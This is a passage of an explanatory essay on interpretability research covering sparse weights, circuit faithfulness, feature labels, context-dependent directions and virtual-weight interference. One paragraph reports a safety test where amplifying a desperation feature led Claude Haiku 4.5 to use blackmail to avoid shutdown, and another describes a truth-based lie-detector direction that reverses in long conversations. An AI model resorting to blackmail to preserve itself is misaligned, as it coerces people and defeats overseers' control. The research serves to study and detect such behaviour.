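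$$h = f_1 - f_2, \qquad h' = 2h$$

When $f_1$ is 3 and $f_2$ is 0, $h$ is 3 and becomes 6. When $f_1$ is 0 and $f_2$ is 3, $h$ is −3 and becomes −6. A single weight of 2 therefore doubles both features. If each feature had its own doubling mechanism with a weight of 2, the two weights would add up to 4, and the network would quadruple the features. Olah and colleagues suggest that in such cases the combined weight may be closer to the larger of the two contributions than to their sum.

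Olah and colleagues accept that it is tempting here to reply that the weight is a single part that doubles whatever it receives. But it is less natural to call the weights one part when there are more dimensions, because two mechanisms may then share their weights only partly and need somewhat different values.

Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of a similar problem in their early decompositions. Some pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the incoming activations pointed strongly along or strongly against the piece's reading direction. The researchers responded with a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens a piece is needed on. A piece needed on 1,000 tokens adds a penalty of $1000 \log_2 1001 \approx 9967$, while two pieces needed on 500 tokens each add $2 \times 500 \log_2 501 \approx 8969$, so the penalty pushes training to split a piece with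 two jobs.

The penalty can split a weight only if the weight has separable parts. Suppose someone divides the doubling weight into a piece for $f_1$ and a piece for $f_2$. When only $f_1$ is active, its piece must supply the full 2, and the output must stay the same whether the other piece is on or off. The other piece must therefore be 0, which leaves nothing to double $f_2$. So the weight has to remain a single piece that doubles either feature, and an inspector must look at the input to find out which one it is doubling.

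### Training a network with few connections

A developer can also train a network in a way that makes it easier to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

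A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many coordinates of the residual stream. The zero weights also give those coordinates a significance they lack in an ordinary transformer. Rotating the stream would make most of these weights nonzero, even if the model's behaviour stayed the same, so training for sparsity favours particular axes.

Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by the size of the circuits the models use. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes (neurons, attention channels, and points where a module reads or writes the stream) that could still perform it with every other node frozen at its average activation. The set had to reach an error of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 0.86. They scored each model by the typical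 number of connections left between the nodes, so a lower score meant a more interpretable model.

By this measure, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary (dense) models that predicted text equally well. Removing only a circuit's few nodes badly damaged performance on the task.

One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron activates on both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and the second's to copy its type. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including these nine, and the other 32 play no part in this task. Only some of the circuit's nodes had the same interpretation across all the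 training text.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over the preceding text, so the signal weakens as the text gets longer. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, even with the whole network running. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. A successful prediction about untested inputs is better evidence for an interpretation than a circuit's small size.

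If a model's total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. In the circuits for harder tasks, concepts are also often still spread over several nodes that have other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a model even when alternatives are available.

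### Small circuits that misdescribe the network

A small, readable circuit may not be the one the network uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. He then checked whether the circuits matched the models they came from.

In one test he searched for a circuit that performs a task the model had no reason to learn. The circuit had to predict "is" after a sentence that begins with a man's name and "when" after one that begins with a woman's name. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes. The larger circuit for the nonsense task is reassuring, but a search that can find a circuit for nonsense can also find one for a real task that the model performs in another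 way.

Drori found such mismatches in circuits for real tasks too. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned network, but in the full network its activation at the end of a sentence did not depend on whether the sentence was a question. One attention head focused on the person's name in the full network but spread its attention evenly in the pruned one. These are direct failures of local meaning, since the label fits the node only after most of the other nodes have been removed.

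Drori's clearest case involves sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", for Leo. He searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman. A circuit can get these right by using the first name, or by using the second and choosing the opposite pronoun. When both people have the same gender, only using the first name works. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on same-gender sentences, so it must largely have been using the first name. Many of the circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on these sentences.

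Drori blames the search procedure and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. He also switched nodes off completely, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed them at their average values. This gave him smaller circuits, but he later thought it might have made them less faithful. A researcher who works on parameter decomposition commented that his group had seen the same thing. If a search can switch off thousands of nodes, it can choose ones whose effects cancel to produce the right answer. He recommended random or adversarial ablation, the kind of test that the six-piece account of "her" had failed. Until someone repeats the comparison with such a search, the figure of 16 shows that sparse models can perform simple tasks with fewer parts, but it doesn't measure how much simpler their real computations are.

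### Describing weights one at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid this problem by keeping the whole network and changing one weight at a time. They ask whether a short description can capture when a weight matters, across all the kinds of text the model learned from.

The researchers set each weight to zero in turn and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and proposed up to 100 short rules in computer code, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule, the researchers switched the weight off everywhere except where the rule applied, then switched the weight off only where the rule applied.

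Suppose that removing a weight raises the model's error by 100 units. Restoring it only where the rule applies reduces this increase to 10, which recovers 90% of the weight's effect. Restoring it only where the rule does not apply reduces the increase to 85, which recovers 15%. The rule's score is the smaller of 90% and 85% (100% − 15%), so it scores 85%. The pass mark is 75%, but a rule that applies to more than half of all tokens fails whatever its score, because it would be too broad to explain anything.

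They sampled nonzero MLP weights from two sparse networks and two dense ones. The table gives the percentage of these weights that passed on the text used to write the rules, on one new sample, and reliably across ten new samples.

| Network | Original text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
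| Dense, general text | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Their abstract says that 12 to 31% of weights have a single short description, which matches none of these columns. The abstract of the conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35% for sparse networks, consistent with the results on one new sample. The strictest test gives about 10 to 15%. Rates also differed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the four networks always ranked in the same order.

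That order is the firmest result. In the dense networks, hardly any weights had a description that held up, as expected from superposition. In the sparse networks, a noticeable minority did, including about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects. This is better evidence for local meaning than small circuits are, because the rest of the network was running normally and nobody had chosen a task beforehand.

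Labels for weights can also be more precise than labels for neurons. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and a researcher looking only at its activations would probably call it a digit detector. It has nine nonzero incoming weights, several of which matter for different kinds of number, such as one-, two- or three-digit numbers. A neuron in the stories model responds to speech verbs such as "whispered". Some of its weights raise its activity on those verbs, while others lower it on verbs of thought such as "believed".

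Most nonzero weights still have no description. Some may have an effect too small to measure, and others may have a role that short rules about nearby tokens cannot express. For one weight, which helps the model avoid closing a string too early, the best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, but the score rose to 0.83 when rules could also refer to the eight tokens before it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore regard their rates as a lower bound.

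Even a perfect rule would cover only part of what a weight means, because it states when the weight matters but not what the weight does. Two weights could have the same description if they mattered on exactly the same tokens, even if one made a word more likely and the other made it less likely. The paper also notes that most parameters in these networks have an explanation if one counts the zeros, which do nothing. In a network where 99% of the weights are zero, only ten of every 1,000 weights are nonzero, and the results suggest that between one and four of those ten have a known rule.

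### Larger models and models already in use

Bushnaq and colleagues say in their forum summary that parameter decomposition is more or less ready for models that people care about. Two other groups had trouble with their method on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (*Weights Read and Write Features*, 2026) applied it to one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights. In the odd-one-out test, a language model judging the pieces was right 20% of the time, the same as guessing. Yan, Huang and colleagues (*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, 2026) found that the original method did not reproduce single matrices accurately enough for their comparison. Both groups were promoting alternatives, and both decomposed one matrix at a time, while Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed a whole model. Still, the good results on the small model may not carry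 over to larger ones.

Cao and colleagues think the problem is that the method learns about a matrix deep inside a large model mainly from changes in the model's final output. They instead train each part to reproduce its share of the matrix's own output, and tie it to one feature in the model's activations, so that the part is active exactly when its feature is. With this method, the judge found the odd one out 62% of the time on the same matrix. Tying parts to features brings the third position closer to the second, since each new part now gets much of its meaning from a feature. Cao and colleagues also show that a transcoder is a special case of their method.

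Yan and colleagues instead bring sparse connections to an already trained network. They approximate a weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, which creates new units between them, each with few connections on either side. This takes less than 1% of the text that comparable methods need, and they tried it on a single matrix of a model with 27 billion weights. But they mainly measure success by how few connections a task needs, and Drori's results show that a circuit can do well on such a measure without being faithful to the model.

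Sparse training from scratch remains limited to small models. Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still call this a challenge in their 2026 survey. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse networks ever to be as efficient as dense ones, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way.

They have a preliminary method for using a sparse network to explain a dense one that has already been trained. They train the sparse network to match the dense one, along with "bridges" that translate each network's activations into the other's at every stage. In one test, they took the component of the sparse network that records the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and translated the change into the dense network. The dense network then became much more likely to close the string with a single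 quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Covering everything a leading model does would take far too much computation, so they suggest training bridged networks only on narrow kinds of text that matter for safety, such as text involving deception or refusal.

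## Whether a part means the same thing on every input

The weight that doubles either of two features has a fixed value, but the input determines which feature it doubles. If many components are like this, a label that is right for one text may be wrong for another. Olah's plan to label features one at a time works only if each label holds on every input. Holists doubt that features meet this condition, while people who construct new components hope to produce some that do.

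### How a fixed part can have different effects

Suppose a ReLU unit $u$ has activation 1 on the word "bank" and 0 on every other word. Two later units read it. One also reads $p$, which is 1 if the text has mentioned a river, and the other reads $q$, which is 1 if the text has mentioned money:

$$w = \max(0,\ u + p - 1), \qquad m = \max(0,\ u + q - 1)$$

The unit $w$ makes words about water more likely, and $m$ does the same for words about finance. The table gives the effect of raising $u$ from 0 to 1.

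| River mentioned | Money mentioned | Change in $w$ | Change in $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | +1 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | +1 |
| Yes | Yes | +1 | +1 |
| No | No | 0 | 0 |

The same word activates $u$ in all four rows, and a short rule covers them: $u$ signals "bank", and each later unit responds if its own subject has come up. A researcher who tested $u$ only on texts about rivers would instead conclude that it promotes words about water, and one who used only financial news would conclude that it promotes words about money. So a component can have different effects on different inputs and still have one meaning, though the cases where nobody can find a short rule are harder.

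### One neuron, several patterns

The BERT neuron that Hendrycks and Hiscott mention is an early example of a label that failed on new inputs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they included several that began with a date. In novels, they included descriptions of people taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

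Annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in the top sentences of 80% of the neurons and in 14% of the random sets. Across four collections of text, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

Another result suggests that a component like this, whose meaning seems to change with the input, often had no meaning in the first place. Directions the team picked at random produced patterns just as often as neurons did (82%). BERT places sentences on similar subjects close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of the space, so the patterns differ between collections. The annotators may have imagined some of the patterns, since one found 40 patterns in 25 sets and another found 30 in 52.

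Some links between neurons and words were consistent across datasets. For about 2% of the pairings of a neuron with a common word, the word became steadily more frequent, or steadily less frequent, as the neuron's activation rose in all four datasets. Chance would produce far fewer such pairings. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

Features from sparse autoencoders can mislead in a similar way. A researcher used them to study how Pythia, a family of small language models, handles relative clauses. In a sentence such as "the keys that the man holds are rusty", the verb must agree with "keys", not "man". Several features seemed to mark nouns as singular or plural, but many of these seemed to respond to something more specific, judging by the texts that activated them most strongly.

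Both observations could be correct. A feature might be strongly active on one kind of plural noun and weakly active on all the others, and the weak signal might be enough for the parts that choose the verb. In that case "plural noun" would describe what the feature does in this circuit, and a label based on its strongest examples would be too narrow. The researcher gave no figures, so we don't know how common this is.

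### Coffee, coffins and cups of poison

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested features by changing the words around their supposed triggers. They used a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights and public autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. Three features with "coffee" in their labels depended on context to very different degrees.

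One feature, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on "coffee" in a normal sentence, on its own and after a string of nonsense. A second, for topics related to coffee, was active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". A third, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on "coffee" alone. It was active mainly on words that followed "cup of" or "drank", including "poison".

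Only the third result casts much doubt on a label. The feature in that result seems to mark whatever someone is drinking, which would be a better label. The word "poison" fits that description in "we drank poison" but not on its own. So the feature may have the same meaning on every input, even though its activation on a word depends on context.

The coffins in the title come from a feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee". It was active on the letters "coff", which also begin "coffin". When the team suppressed it, the model continued a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral with words such as "casket" rather than "coffin". The feature's trigger and effect both match the letters "coff" rather than the label. Similarly, a feature labelled as referring to hazards or influential experiences was active on the word "exposure" even in a passage about photography.

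Ronge and colleagues chose examples to show what can go wrong and did not estimate how many features have bad labels. They also found well-behaved features, including an abstract one for regret and sadness. Their results still show that a reader can't tell from a label how much a feature depends on context.

Dependence on context can also be regular enough to work out in advance. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied six attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. These heads spread their attention over many earlier words and depend only weakly on what the words are. Their combined effect on a neuron is therefore close to a weighted sum over the surrounding text:

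$$\text{effect} \approx \sum_i \text{pos}_i \cdot c(x_i)$$

Here $c(x_i)$ is a fixed amount for each word, and $\text{pos}_i$ depends on the word's position. Gibson calculated these amounts from the model's weights and one sample text, which he used to set the scale of each head. For one neuron, words such as "London" and "colour" had large positive amounts, while "Texas" and "color" had large negative ones. The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English, even though it was not active on the sample text.

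Gibson found at least 100 neurons that respond to the surrounding text in this way. On 1,000 other texts, the predicted and true effects had a typical correlation of 0.95. The method was less accurate on texts with an unusual share of very common words, such as the Bible, and it covers only the first layer. Within those limits, the Commonwealth neuron can activate quite differently on the same word "the" and still have a single meaning. Gibson also notes that his results are less vulnerable to the illusion in BERT because he started from the weights rather than from a particular collection of text.

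### What activates a feature and what it causes

The "coff" feature's trigger and effect matched, but a feature's trigger and effect often differ. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured how often the two match in two versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction would promote if it went straight to the model's output. A feature's input score is the share of its strongest triggers that appear on this list. Its output score is high if amplifying the feature after the neutral words "In my experience," makes the model likely to produce a token from the list.

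Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. One in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an output score of 0.81 and makes the model write about hair, but none of its strongest triggers are on its list of words about hair. In general, features in the first half of the model had high input scores and those in the last third had high output scores. Features in between scored low on both, so neither their triggers nor their effects matched the words on their lists.

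The difference matters to anyone who uses features to control a model. On a public benchmark, leaving out features with low output scores raised the steering result from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at a later one. Asking for the desired subject in the prompt scored about 1.07. The output score is itself a small steering test, so we would expect it to predict steering. But *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that the features whose activation correlates best with a behaviour are not the best ones for producing it.

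One remedy is to label features by their effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues either calculated which words a feature's direction promotes, or amplified the feature and recorded which words became more likely. They then tested whether a judge could use a feature's label to pick which of three texts the feature had influenced. For autoencoder features in Gemma 2's residual stream, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with labels based on what triggers the feature, and 57% or 55% of the time with labels based on its effects, depending on the method. Labels that combined triggers and effects did better than either.

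They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features. The labels were similar in 41 cases. In 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23, the label based on effects was a more general version of the other. In the remaining 13, the labels had no clear relation. The sample included only labels that had passed tests of both triggers and effects, so disagreement may be more common among features in general.

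Looking at a feature's effects on the output can reveal inputs that activate it, even if a dataset contains none. Some features seem dead because no text in a large collection activates them. When researchers wrote prompts using the words that such features promote or suppress, the prompts activated 62% of the apparently dead features in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in the MLPs.

Two features can also respond to similar inputs and promote similar words, yet affect the model's answers differently. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), a preliminary note from Anthropic, describes two features that both respond to the word "green" and promote words for green. Both were active when the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no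 effect. The second feature connects mainly to later features for colour codes in computer programs. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from the correct code to the code for blue.

To test whether such connections help in general, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular question when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to be that feature. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

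| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same texts, and words it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| The same texts, and later features it affects | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did little better than chance when given only the texts that activate a feature. The researchers chose features that looked alike, so such texts will usually be more useful than this result suggests. Information about later features helped, but ten groups are too few to say by how much.

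The researchers also tried the method on a safety test in which a model learns that it will be shut down and could use blackmail to prevent this. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others seemed to concern discussing it. That feature was also the only one that made the model resort to blackmail when amplified. It would have been hard to tell which feature to watch from what activated them alone.

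### Features that respond to single words

Some features respond to a word wherever it appears, so their triggers can be found without studying many texts. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, developed one method for these features and another for features that depend on context. Both use transcoders, because a transcoder separates what is fixed from what varies with the input, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had pointed out. The direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one is

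$$\text{activation of the earlier feature} \times (d \cdot e),$$

where $d$ is the direction the earlier feature writes along and $e$ is the direction the later feature reads along. The activation changes with the input, while $d \cdot e$ is a virtual weight and stays the same.

The first method, WeightLens, lists words that might activate a feature by finding unusually large fixed connections to it, either from words or from earlier features that already have labels. Many large connections are never used on real text, so the method then runs the model on each word alone and keeps only the words that activate the feature. It found confirmed words for 59% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 33% in a small Gemma model and 25% in a small Llama model. In the Gemma and Llama models, features with confirmed words were most common in the early layers and least common in the middle.

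These percentages probably overstate how many features one can fully understand from the weights. For example, one feature is active on code for drawing graphs and has a strong connection from an earlier feature for words such as "plots". But "plots" alone does not activate it, so WeightLens discards that word and keeps "receptor", which does activate the feature but has nothing to do with graphs. Where WeightLens found no label, the usual method of labelling features from texts also did poorly, so features that depend on context are hard to describe by either method.

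CircuitLens, which the team developed for those features, records the earlier features and attention heads that contributed to a feature's activation on each text, then groups texts with similar contributors. In the Gemma model, features in the first layer had about one group each, while features in layer 7 had 4.5 on average. Different combinations of earlier components can therefore activate the same feature.

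A feature can be activated through several routes and still have one meaning. The number of groups also depends on how similar the contributors must be for texts to be grouped together. With a strict setting, one feature for colour words had separate groups for white clothes and for green or black containers, but with a looser setting, the texts formed one group of adjectives for colour and material.

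CircuitLens can also trace which output words a feature influenced. One feature in layer 21 activates on the word "on" and on certain verbs, but its main effect is to help produce phrases such as "based on" and "the basis of", sometimes several words later. A label based only on the words that activate the feature would miss this effect.

### A direction that reverses during a conversation

Tests within single conversations give striking evidence that a component's meaning can change. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, searched Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion weights, for a direction that separates true answers from false ones. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, each followed by "yes" or "no", and recorded the model's activations on that answer.

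The direction they found worked well until they told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. False answers then scored higher than true ones. The direction might have represented the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The team therefore found a new direction using data that included opposite-day examples, so that the direction had to track the truth in both situations.

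The new direction also reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it made claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. By the end, false answers about the subject of the conversation scored higher than true ones, while scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same. The results were similar whether the model had written its side of the conversation or the team had supplied a script. When the script had the model argue both sides of a debate about consciousness, the scores switched back and forth with the side it was taking. Science fiction stories had a much weaker effect, even one about a language model that becomes conscious.

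A lie detector based on this direction would fail in such conversations, but that doesn't prove that the direction's meaning changed. When a thermometer's reading changes, its scale usually still means the same thing. The direction might represent what is true according to the character the model is playing. That would explain why the scores followed the two sides of the debate, and why the scores for basic science didn't change, since a character who claims to be conscious has no reason to change their mind about sound. Lampinen and colleagues also think the results fit role-play. However, they tested only a small number of conversations and derived their direction from labelled examples, so features found by a sparse autoencoder might behave differently.

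### A wrong label, a wrong part or a new role

When a label fails on new inputs, the label may be wrong, the component may be a poor choice of part, or the component's role may have changed. Ronge and colleagues raised the first two possibilities for their "exposure" feature, and added that the steering might have failed. Researchers could distinguish these explanations with a series of tests.

Researchers could first collect inputs on which the label works and inputs on which it fails, choosing cases where the component is about equally active. They could then write a new label from half of these inputs and check whether it predicts the component's triggers and effects on the other half. If it does, the component meant the same thing on both kinds of input, and only the original label was wrong. The labels "the letters 'coff'" and "green as a colour code" look like successful corrections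 of this kind, although nobody has tested them on this scale.

If no single label works, researchers could look for a better part by splitting the component or finding a new direction using both kinds of input, as Lampinen and colleagues did after their opposite-day experiment. The new parts would need labels that hold on fresh inputs, because inventing a separate part for every text would also give perfectly stable labels. Neuron 221 in BERT was probably a poor choice of part, because random directions gave equally convincing patterns.

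A component really changes role only if changing it by the same amount has different effects on the two kinds of input, and no other choice of parts would behave more consistently. The doubling weight comes close, since no one can split it into one piece for each feature, but one could still say that it always doubles what it receives. Gibson raises another possibility. In models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, as many current ones do, an attention head might attend to copies of the current word among tokens at even positions and to the continuation of a repeated sequence among tokens at odd ones. After a preliminary look at Pythia models, he could not rule this out.

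Even a head like that would be simple to describe, as doing one job at even positions and another at odd ones. If most changes of role follow rules this short, or depend on only one or two other components, molecularism is enough to explain them. Support for holism would have to come from cases where the rule can't be stated without referring to a large part of the network. None of these studies found such a case, but none was designed to look for one.

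The conversation experiments do not settle whether the direction's role changes with context. Lampinen and colleagues measured the direction after the model had received an answer, so they could not check whether it influenced the choice of answer. In a separate experiment, they changed the activations before the model answered, and the same change sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. Showing that the role had changed would require finding the direction again using data from many such conversations and checking whether the reversal remains.

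## Whether the weights between features can be read without looking at inputs

For Olah's plan to work, features must keep their meaning on every input, and the weights between them must also make sense. Researchers could then describe a network once, from its weights, instead of studying its behaviour on one text after another.

In a transformer, the weights between features are usually virtual weights, which are the same for every input. The virtual weight between two features is how much the second feature's input rises when the first is active at strength 1. Voss and colleagues calculated an early version, called expanded weights, in 2021.

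### Five features in two dimensions

Because of superposition, many virtual weights are misleading even between exactly the right features. Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores five features as arrows of length 1, 72 degrees apart, and the network only has to pass each feature on unchanged. The intended weights are 1 from each feature to itself and 0 to the other four. If the arrows are the columns of a matrix $W$, the actual virtual weights are the entries of $W^\top W$:

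$$W^\top W \approx \begin{pmatrix}1&0.31&-0.81&-0.81&0.31\\ 0.31&1&0.31&-0.81&-0.81\\ -0.81&0.31&1&0.31&-0.81\\ -0.81&-0.81&0.31&1&0.31\\ 0.31&-0.81&-0.81&0.31&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each entry is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The connection between the first two features serves no purpose in the network and exists only because their arrows are not perpendicular. If the first feature stood for Arabic text and the second for DNA sequences, someone reading the top row would wrongly conclude that DNA is weak evidence for Arabic.

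Other arrangements of the arrows would move this interference around without removing it. The squares of the 20 unwanted entries add up to 7.5, and no five arrows of length 1 in a plane can have a lower total. (The matrix has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, and they add up to 5. The squares of all 25 entries add up to the squares of those eigenvalues, which is at least 2.5² + 2.5² = 12.5, and the diagonal accounts for only 5 of that.)

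As with three features in a plane, the network can tolerate this if its features are rarely active together. When only the first feature is active, max(0, ·) removes the two negative readings in the top row. A bias of −0.31 would also remove the two false positive readings, but it would lower the true reading from 1 to 0.69. The network therefore works reasonably well even though 20 of its 25 virtual weights serve no purpose.

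Olah described the general problem in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* and called it weight superposition. Let $M^*_{ij}$ be the ideal weight from feature $i$ in one layer to feature $j$ in the next, and let $x_i$ and $y_j$ be the arrows that represent these features. The matrix that the network stores is then roughly

$$M \approx \sum_{i,j} M^*_{ij}\, y_j x_i^\top,$$

and the virtual weight from feature $k$ to feature $l$ is

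$$y_l^\top M x_k \approx \sum_{i,j} M^*_{ij}\,(y_l\cdot y_j)(x_i\cdot x_k).$$

Every ideal weight contributes to this sum unless its features are at right angles to the ones in question. For example, if the ideal weight from "wheel" to "car" is 1, and the arrow for "violin" overlaps with the arrow for "wheel" by 0.31, then "violin" also gets a weight of 0.31 to "car".

Some of these unplanned contributions are useful. Olah noticed in 2023 that weights in superposition seemed able to reinforce one another. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) similarly shows that a network can arrange correlated features so that interference strengthens the signal. If "snow" and "skiing" often occur together, a positive weight between them may improve the network's guesses. The same weight of 0.31 could therefore be useful between one pair of features and harmful between another, depending on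 the data.

### Telling real weights from interference

Olah and colleagues studied the problem in a toy network where they knew which weights should exist. The network had to copy 100 features through a 20-dimensional layer, with each feature active on 2% of inputs. Of its 10,000 virtual weights, only the 100 that connect a feature to itself were needed for copying.

Interference can be defined in two ways. In the first, it is the difference between a virtual weight and the ideal weight. One could approximate the ideal weights by expanding the network into a larger one with a separate weight for every pair of features, then training it further. The result would not be exact, because the larger network might also learn things that the original never represented. In the second, a weight is interference if removing it leaves the network's error unchanged or lowers it.

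Which weights are worst can depend on which of these definitions is used. In the five-feature example, −0.81 is further from the ideal value of 0 than 0.31 is. But if the network has no bias and only one feature is active, a weight of 0.31 always produces a false reading, while a weight of −0.81 does no harm because max(0, ·) turns the negative reading into 0.

This lets networks have large weights between features that never occur together. Olah and colleagues trained another toy network on two groups of 100 features, with features from only one group active at a time. The weights between the groups varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative. So a large weight may mean that two features are unrelated.

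The researchers also trained the copying network twice from different random starting values and compared the corresponding weights. The 100 real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but an interference weight's value in one network did not predict its value in the other. Longer training made the interference weights more orderly, but they still did not match between the networks, while the real weights agreed perfectly. Anthropic's researchers had seen a similar pattern in 2023, when they compared the weights from matching features to output words in two small language models.

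In this toy network, a reader could find most of the real weights by picking out the large ones. That does not work as well in language models. Olah and colleagues give the example of a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The feature's useful weights overlap in size with its interference weights. They reproduced this overlap in a harder toy network, which had to compute random connections among 128 features using 16 dimensions.

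Neither definition is practical for a large model. A dictionary of 30 million features has about 900 trillion pairs, and someone would have to train or test a weight for each. The team therefore compared four signs that a weight is real that are easier to compute: its size, its average effect, its average effect when the target feature is strongly active, and how often it has any effect. None of these separates real weights from interference perfectly. The results looked much more promising when the team measured how much of the total benefit each method kept instead of how many real weights it found, because some real weights matter far more than others.

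*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that scoring weights one at a time ignores how they interact when removed together. Its method learns a ranking of all the weights in a similar toy network, then keeps only those at the top. Removing some of the interference weights lowered the network's error.

### One prompt at a time

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic avoided much of the interference in language models by studying one prompt at a time. In *Circuit Tracing*, they replaced a model's MLPs with a transcoder whose features can write to all later layers. For a given prompt, they kept the attention patterns fixed and multiplied each feature's activation by its weights to later features, including routes through the attention heads. An inactive feature has activation 0, so all its links disappear, including those due to interference. Only about a hundred of the transcoder's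 millions of features are active on each token. They drew the remaining links as an attribution graph and removed those with little influence on the answer.

One graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Along one route, features for a final 6 and a final 9 lead to features for a sum ending in 5. Along another, features for numbers near 30 and near 59 lead to a rough estimate of the sum, about 92. The final digit and the estimate together give 95. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98.

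A graph like this explains only a single prompt, and it does not show why the attention heads attended to the positions they did. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later says "Aunt" again, the graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because the name had come up earlier, but not how the model used the word "Aunt" to find the name.

The researchers also looked at weights that hold for every prompt. In an 18-layer model, many of the largest virtual weights of a feature that makes the model name a game linked it to features with no obvious relation to games. The researchers then checked a sample of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights (the top one in a million), a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in that text. Those weights may have been interference, although a larger sample might have included a few places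 where the model uses them.

To filter out such weights, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each virtual weight $V_{ij}$ by a measure of how often its two features are active together:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\; V_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of the source and target features, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large amount of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, with each token counted in proportion to how active the target is. A weight of 3 between features that are never active together gets a score of 0, while a weight of 0.1 gets a score of 0.8 if this average is 8.

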